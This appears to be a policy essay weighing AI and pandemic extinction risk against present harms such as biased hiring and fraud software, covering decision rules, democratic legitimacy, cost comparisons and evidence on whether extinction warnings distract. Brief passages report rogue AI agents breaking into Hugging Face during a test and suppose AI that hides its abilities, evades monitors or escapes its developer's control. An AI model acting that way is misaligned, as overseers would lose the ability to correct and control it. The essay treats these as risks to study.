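| Expected value | No rule on the optimists' estimate; licensing on the pessimists' or the average |
| Maxipok | Ban |
| Strict precaution | Ban |
| Maximin | Ban, but not within Sunstein's limits |
| British nuclear limits | Licensing, or possibly no rule, on the optimists' estimate; ban on the pessimists' or the average |
| Robust choice | Licensing |

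A government could justify having no rule only if it relied entirely on the optimists. Otherwise, the choice is between licensing and a ban, and it depends partly on the assumption that licensing removes 90% of the risk. To be better than a ban, licensing would have to remove at least 78% of the risk on the average estimate, and at least 89% on the pessimists'. The record of past governance offers little evidence for reductions that large.

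### Who should decide

Choosing one of these rules means deciding how many lives to give up for a given gain in safety, and expertise in viruses or AI doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision for everyone else. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has too much influence over such questions. Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from very rich donors.

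Their main charge is that the field builds this group's values into its definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that humanity could achieve. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. Like Beard and Torres, they trace the definition to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. They cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

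The definition of existential catastrophe can change which policies someone supports. A permanent ban on one kind of virus would not prevent technological maturity, but a permanent halt to most AI research might. Someone who applied Maxipok with Bostrom's definition could therefore count the halt as a catastrophe. Toby Ord uses the vaguer phrase "humanity's long-term potential", and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they have decided what it is.

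This criticism is much weaker when the danger is extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and recommend studying its probability separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Someone arguing for governing a technology can do this by using only estimates of the probability of extinction and stating separately how much weight they give to future generations.

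Cremer and Kemp also think the field relies too heavily on expected value. The probabilities are often personal judgements, and multiplying them by a value that one group has chosen can make the result look objective. Phillips-Robins, who was not replying to them, shares some of this concern. He would have agencies begin with a numerical analysis but also make a convincing case in words, especially when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. But he would keep the numbers, because intuition and the precautionary principle are just as open to bias. The invented case supports him, because the numbers make it obvious that a ban would lose 50 million lives, which would be easy to miss in a general appeal to caution.

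The most serious warning in *Democratising Risk* is that the response to a threat can itself do harm. Governments often react to threats by taking emergency powers and then keeping them, a habit that Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the basis for lasting mass surveillance. The danger of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction could justify even more extreme measures, such as the global surveillance that Bostrom has considered. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, because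 a government may take more powers when its response is already going badly.

They also complain that researchers, assuming that nobody can stop technological progress, dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. But this complaint partly conflicts with their fear of state power, since a ban on something easy to make in secret might need intrusive inspections.

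Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to have the final say through surveys and deliberative assemblies. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill many of them. They note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But voters can see a famine, and may find it much harder to judge an invisible risk from a new virus. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Sunstein observes that scholars once gave those two technologies as good cases for maximin, and that the examples now look badly out of date.

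Without mentioning Cremer and Kemp, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about the limits of longtermist policy. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think there are moral as well as practical reasons not to impose it on them. They want longtermists to commit to asking governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus any that citizens are willing to fund for the sake of future people. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

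They argue that this restraint would reduce safety only slightly, because each extra measure achieves less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. A measure that halves either chance lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but a second measure that halves the other chance lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

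Their proposal addresses much of the worry that one group will impose its values, but it goes less far than Cremer and Kemp would like. Experts would still supply the disputed probabilities, and willingness to pay is not the same as a vote after public debate. A cost-benefit test also gives little protection against emergency powers, since lost freedom is hard to price. *Beyond Existential Risk* addresses that danger more directly by recommending that power over advanced AI be spread among countries and companies, and that major treaties lapse unless governments renew them.

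None of these proposals fully settles who should decide about a danger that crosses borders. If one country licensed the engineered viruses, its voters would accept a risk on behalf of billions of people who had no vote. If it banned them, patients in other countries might die for lack of a cure. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies of citizens from around the world, but no such assembly has the power to enforce a licence or a ban.

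## Weighing extinction risk against near-term harms

The argument's sixth premise is that preventing extinction is worth more than other uses of the same effort. In debates about AI, the main alternative is addressing near-term harms, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss. Many researchers who study these harms think they should come first.

### The case for people harmed now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Three days later the four objected in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter focused on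 imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that companies were already causing. Their examples included workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and immigrants facing automated border controls.

These harms are happening now, so nobody has to estimate their probability. Many of the victims were already poor or had little power. A company that profits from wronging people also owes them a remedy. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

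Governments can also test remedies for present harms. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of benefit fraud. The state later reviewed about 63,000 of the agency's fraud findings. About 85% of those made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those with some staff involvement. Human involvement appears to have helped, but not nearly enough. The state also learned from the review whom it had to repay.

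Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI. A law professor writing in Flux argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing bias or pollution, and that saying a product could end humanity makes it sound powerful. Gebru made a similar charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* in October 2026. She thinks company leaders market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, and calls the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

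The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 fits her description. But a company's motive for repeating a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and some of the people making it have no product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google so he could discuss the danger openly. The charge is a better reason for not letting companies choose the remedy than for dismissing the risk.

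In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that inequality, mass surveillance and damage to democracy matter far more than catastrophe if people keep control of AI and it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which acts against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would.

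The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because astronomers could watch the asteroid without bringing it closer, while developers can learn how a much more capable AI behaves only by building something like it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system that misreads commands to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. That would protect against many faults, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had trusted them with a job.

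Narayanan and Kapoor have since written less about present harms. In September 2025 they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were turning to the medium-term future of AI. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so its slow spread gives little protection against misuse. They still want governments to strengthen society's defences before restricting what companies can release. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, notes that their case against aggressive safety laws doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

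### The case for preventing extinction first

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with reducing risks like pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), the signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement does not rank extinction above present harms, but there is a strong case for doing so.

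One reason to prioritise extinction risk is its scale. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million people now alive. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so ending it for a decade would save about six million.

Another reason to prioritise extinction risk is that nobody could remedy extinction afterwards. Michigan could repay the people it had falsely accused, although refunds could not undo every bankruptcy. Extinction would end all other efforts to improve people's lives, including efforts to make software fair.

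Governments may also get only one chance to act. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, thinks future groups of rogue AI agents could hide their tracks better. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, she says she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear "before it's too late". *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts that AI will start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. If that is right, a government could still regulate hiring software in ten years' time but might have lost the chance to prevent a catastrophe. However, regulating later would not undo the harm to people the software had already rejected.

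The last reason is neglect, since an extra person can probably achieve more on a problem that few people work on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He has an interest in how governments see AI, and his remark would apply to discrimination as much as to extinction. Neglect is also a reason to prioritise a risk only if extra effort would lower it, and a problem may have few people working on it because nobody knows what to do.

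### Comparing the next $10 million

To decide where to spend its next $10 million, a government needs to know how much the money would reduce extinction risk and how much it would reduce near-term harms, such as biased hiring software, over the same period. It can't decide this from the size of each problem alone, whether that is eight billion possible deaths or the number of people the software rejects. It should also treat later effects in the same way. An analyst who counts the people who would never be born after an extinction should also count the children who grow up poorer because their parents were wrongly refused work.

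The table compares staff checks on benefit decisions with extra work on AI safety.

| | Staff checks on fraud findings | Work to prevent extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and period | $10 million over ten years | $10 million over ten years |
| Size of the problem | 85 in 100 automated findings wrong (measured) | 0.05% to 0.4% chance in ten years (judged) |
| What the money buys | 100,000 checks at $100 each (judged) | 40 years of specialists' work at $250,000 a year (judged) |
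| Effect | 41 fewer wrong findings in every 100 (measured) | Chance lower by 1 in 40 million (judged) |
| Expected result | 41,000 fewer false accusations (partly measured) | 200 fewer deaths (judged) |

The checks use Michigan's error rates. Even the measured effect is uncertain, because the agency didn't assign cases to its staff at random, and the software may have handled weaker cases. For AI, the range of probabilities comes from the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, spread evenly over the years to 2100. The effect is a proportional share of the 0.1-point cut that Shulman and Thornley expect from their $400 billion programme, assuming that the catastrophe they consider is extinction.

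If each life is worth $7 million, 200 lives are worth $1.4 billion. The staff checks would then be the better choice only if each false accusation did more than about $34,000 of harm. If the safety work achieved only a hundredth as much, the threshold would fall to about $340, and the checks would almost certainly be better. The available evidence does not rule out either estimate of the safety work's effect, so the comparison cannot settle the choice. Someone who favours the safety work has to explain why $10 million would lower the risk by anything like 1 in 40 million.

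Another $10 million may also achieve much less than the previous $10 million did. Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, so extra checks there would correct far fewer mistakes now than before. In AI safety, the first reliable test of whether a model hides its abilities could be far more useful than the tenth.

A government also has to ration its time. Suppose a legislature has ten days this session for technology bills, and a licensing law for advanced AI needs eight days while a law on hiring software needs four. It has the money for both laws but time for only one. In practice the choice is seldom so stark. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, according to *AI as Normal Technology*.

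Expert staff cannot always move between work on near-term harms and work on extinction risk. An employment lawyer who can spot illegal discrimination would usually be little help in testing whether an AI evades its monitors, so moving her to that work would weaken one effort without helping the other much. A machine-learning engineer might be able to do either job, so the two aims do compete for people with those skills. It is therefore better to account for money, legislative time and staff separately, because a policy that costs little money may use up most of a scarcer resource.

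### Small harms that add up

Some people reject the choice between reducing extinction risk and addressing present harms because they think present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent AI escapes control and takes over. An accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

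Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. AI propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. False stories that people already believe make it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have caused the collapse on its own.

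This kind of risk can go into the same comparison as any other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a severe shock in a decade, and that public distrust raises the chance of such a shock leading to permanent collapse from 0.1% to 0.2%. Removing the distrust would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole programme. Kasirzadeh offers no estimates of her own, but the example shows how a small effect on society's resilience could matter a great deal.

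Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness explains why a collapse might spread around the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild or why communities with few outside connections would die. Her scenario is therefore much better support for a global catastrophe than for extinction.

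Narayanan and Kapoor also want gradual harms to get more attention, but they think these harms are unlikely to be existential. They point out that Kasirzadeh's account still depends largely on attackers, whereas they worry about companies pursuing profit in the usual way.

On the accumulative view, not every present harm is an existential risk. A biased hiring program can ruin careers without weakening a power grid. Anyone who wants to regulate it as an existential risk has to show how it would contribute to a collapse. They could more easily defend the same rule by arguing that discrimination is wrong.

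Kasirzadeh proposes that international bodies closely control the development of the most advanced AI, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She also proposes a network of regulators that would watch separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She leaves it to later work to decide how much accumulated damage should count as critical. Without that threshold, the regulators could collect data for years without knowing when to act, while the danger grew.

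### Measures that serve both aims

Others avoid the choice by looking for policies that help with both kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy "no regret" if it would be useful however AI develops. Their examples include incident reporting, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* similarly lists incident response and monitoring of AI's spread under societal resilience. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people with opposite expectations of AI already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The two had yet to see concrete action on these from the US federal government.

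A policy's details determine whether it serves both aims. An incident database could collect reports of wrongful arrests as well as reports of AI agents leaving their test environments. If companies had to report only incidents that killed someone, the database would miss most cases of both.

Audits for near-term harms and audits for extinction risk overlap only partly. An auditor of hiring software can compare how often it accepts people from different groups. If it accepts 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign. An auditor worried about extinction has to find out whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone make a pathogen, and there is no agreed ratio for that. One law could give both auditors access to a company's records, but the government would still have to pay for two sets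 of tests and find two kinds of specialist.

A disease surveillance network that tests wastewater for genetic material can detect ordinary influenza and might also detect an engineered virus before many people fall ill. The network would save lives in ordinary years, so its staff would get practice and its managers could see whether it worked.

### Where the overlap ends

Some protections against extinction do almost nothing for people whom AI harms today. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any existing model had used, according to Lawfare. If a government made that figure a hard limit, a company could still use a tiny fraction of that computing power to train a program on its past hiring decisions and have it rank job applicants, and the program might learn to repeat old discrimination. Some hiring software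 runs on the largest models, but a limit on training would not stop employers from misusing models that already exist.

Measures against near-term harms can do just as little to reduce extinction risk. A rule against discriminatory hiring would protect many applicants, but it would not stop anyone from ordering the DNA for a dangerous virus.

A few policies reduce one danger and increase the other. If companies release their models openly, smaller firms can compete and hospitals can use the models to find weaknesses in their own computers. But nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Limiting advanced AI to a few companies would avoid this but concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work on such questions. For now they cautiously favour openness, and they want governments to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

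That advice works only if governments notice the change in time, and Cotra is not confident that they will. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their May 2026 essay that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. They see some merit in testing models before release, partly because even a short delay can help if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems. A short delay would help much less against an AI that its own developer could not control.

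### Laboratory infections and engineered pandemics

A similar comparison can be made in biology, where the data are better. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues reviewed published reports of laboratory accidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people who had caught infections at work, eight of whom died. The true numbers are probably higher, because many infections go unreported. Ordinary safety measures protect these workers, and a laboratory can count its accidents to see whether safer needles or better training reduce them.

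The danger of a pandemic is much harder to measure. Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance a year that an American laboratory accident would start one. If it killed seven million people, roughly the official COVID-19 count, the expected toll would be 140 to 7,000 deaths a year. Even at the lower figure, cutting the danger by 1% would save an expected 1.4 lives a year, whereas preventing every death in Blacksell's review would have saved about one life every three years. On these figures, preventing a pandemic deserves more money, although almost everything on that side of the comparison rests on judgement.

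Extinction contributes little to this result if we count only people alive today. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. If every one of those cases were an extinction, that would add 800,000 expected deaths to each pandemic, compared with the seven million from an ordinary one. A government could therefore justify most of its spending on pandemic prevention without mentioning extinction. Extinction would matter more if the government gave great weight to future generations, or if engineered pathogens were much more likely to kill everyone than assumed.

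Protecting laboratory workers and preventing pandemics often require the same precautions. In 2004 two researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS in separate laboratory infections. The virus spread to several other people and killed one researcher's mother. Better precautions would have protected both the researchers and the public.

Safer needles and DNA order screening cannot replace each other, because safer needles protect laboratory technicians from cuts, while screening is meant to stop terrorists from making pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor support screening partly because it helps whether or not an attacker has used AI. A laboratory director with a fixed safety budget can reasonably spend it on the technicians, for whom the laboratory is directly responsible. Screening protects people in every country, so it needs money from governments.

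## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings are harmful because they draw attention away from the people AI is already hurting. In May 2023, researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The next month, a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said such warnings divert money and legislators' attention.

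### Four versions of the claim

The distraction claim could mean that, because of the warnings, the public worries less about present harms, newspapers cover them less, donors give less to work on them, or legislators do less about them. Evidence for one version does not establish the others. For example, a senator might drop a bill on hiring software without any change in public opinion.

Every version of the claim is about cause and effect, so a fall in present harms' share of attention is not enough to prove it. Suppose a newspaper prints 10 stories about AI a week, two of them on discrimination. After the warnings it prints 15, with five on extinction and still two on discrimination. Discrimination's share has fallen from 20% to 13%, but readers get as many stories about it as before. The extra AI stories may have replaced football reports or film reviews. A rise in stories about discrimination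 would not disprove the claim either, because there might have been even more without the warnings.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weak steps in one common form of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction too. Even if the talk attracted investors, it would not follow that discrimination received less attention. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

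### Public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test how such narratives affect public opinion. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

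In February participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

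| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
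| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on concern about immediate harm were also increases, though only the February increase was clearly more than chance.

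The fall of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Discrimination may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The larger June experiment did not replicate this result. Its unadjusted P-value implies that the true effect among its participants was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely for that group. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so British readers may respond differently.

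In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the two harms about equal in impact, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean everyone dying.

Reading five headlines in a survey is very different from following the news for years. By 2024 many participants had probably already seen warnings about extinction, and these may have affected even the group that read no headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has to choose which bills to spend time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented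 harms less visible.

In Google search data, which cover a longer period, searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were more common after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before them. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, an increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk from AI went with an increase of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of about 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model controls for general interest in AI but not for other things that probably influenced both kinds of search. People also look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

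Together, the experiments and the searches give little support to the claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms. Hoes's own claim is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

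### Press coverage

Extinction is a small part of newspaper coverage of AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, and each could fall into several categories.

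| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Environmental damage, a present harm, received about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. These percentages are approximate because the sample leaves out paywalled articles and the model made mistakes.

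In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers classified articles from six countries under a different scheme. Social, economic and environmental risks, which form a single category in this scheme, again received the most coverage. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI.

Testing whether extinction warnings displaced other concerns requires a comparison over time, which these percentages do not provide. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison using opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of 74 pieces about AI, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks and 11 mainly about long-term risks. One mathematician wrote four of those 11. After the release of ChatGPT, the number of pieces on short-term risks increased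 much more than the number on long-term risks. No politician wrote about long-term risks. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written a piece arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so her colleagues classified that piece.

Coverage may have become vaguer rather than shifting from present harms to extinction. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), language related to danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the total after ChatGPT appeared, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones. Readers learn little from such articles about either extinction or present harms such as discrimination.

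Company announcements may take more news coverage away from present harms than extinction risk does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. The extinction warnings of 2023 came well after that study, so they cannot explain why critical reporting was scarce then. Overall, the evidence counts against the claim that extinction risk has pushed present harms out of the news. It can't rule out a smaller effect, such as an editor with room for one article on AI's dangers choosing one about extinction.

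### Research money

There is much less evidence on funding, and it comes mainly from a few grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

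These grants show that some prominent critics of extinction warnings could still raise money. But the Ford Foundation already supported this work, and its officers may have planned the August grants before the warnings began. The claim about funding is more plausible for donors without a settled view, and for universities deciding which researchers to hire. A better test would follow one budget that could fund either kind of research, such as a government's AI programme, and check whether work on discrimination lost money as work on extinction gained it. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to believe or reject the claim.

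### Legislation

Present harms remained on the political agenda after the warnings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. The same year, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. These bills show that some legislators had noticed the problems, but not that Congress would spend time on them.

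The UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four risk roundtables covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. This is reasonable if those processes have enough time and support, but ministers who have just hosted a summit on catastrophic risk may feel that the government has already dealt with AI.

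The European Union has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, while its rules for the most capable models are already in force. This would be expected if extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, but the European Commission said it postponed the rules because the technical standards were not ready and it wanted to reduce costs for business.

The strongest version of the claim, that extinction warnings make legislators forget present harms altogether, has been false so far. A weaker version, that the warnings lead legislators to pass fewer laws on those harms or to pass them later, remains unproven. Interviews with legislators and their staff could help test it, especially if they covered bills that ran out of time.

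### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who worry about extinction think warning about it is a poor strategy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. The four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk. Their finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for a cause they share, but it also supports the kind of campaign their organisations run.

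Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, except for a brief peak around the May 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI.

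A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

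This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also measures what people say would move them, which may not match what they do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist accounted for most of the poor result for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so abstract language may be more of a problem than the size of the disaster.

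Polls support the more general point that people who believe in the danger seldom make it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, because voters can care about issues outside their top two. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. That result may overstate their concern, because the institute campaigns for AI safety and people readily agree with statements that don't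 commit them to anything.

Both polls came before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real event to describe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions with a dial. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with all the groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face attack, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Small groups like these can help campaigners choose a message, but they can't show how many people would act on it.

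If campaigners follow this advice, concern about extinction will draw more attention to present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about those harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that the campaign might achieve only smaller reforms. Age limits on chatbots, for example, could protect some children without making it harder for an AI to escape its developer's control.
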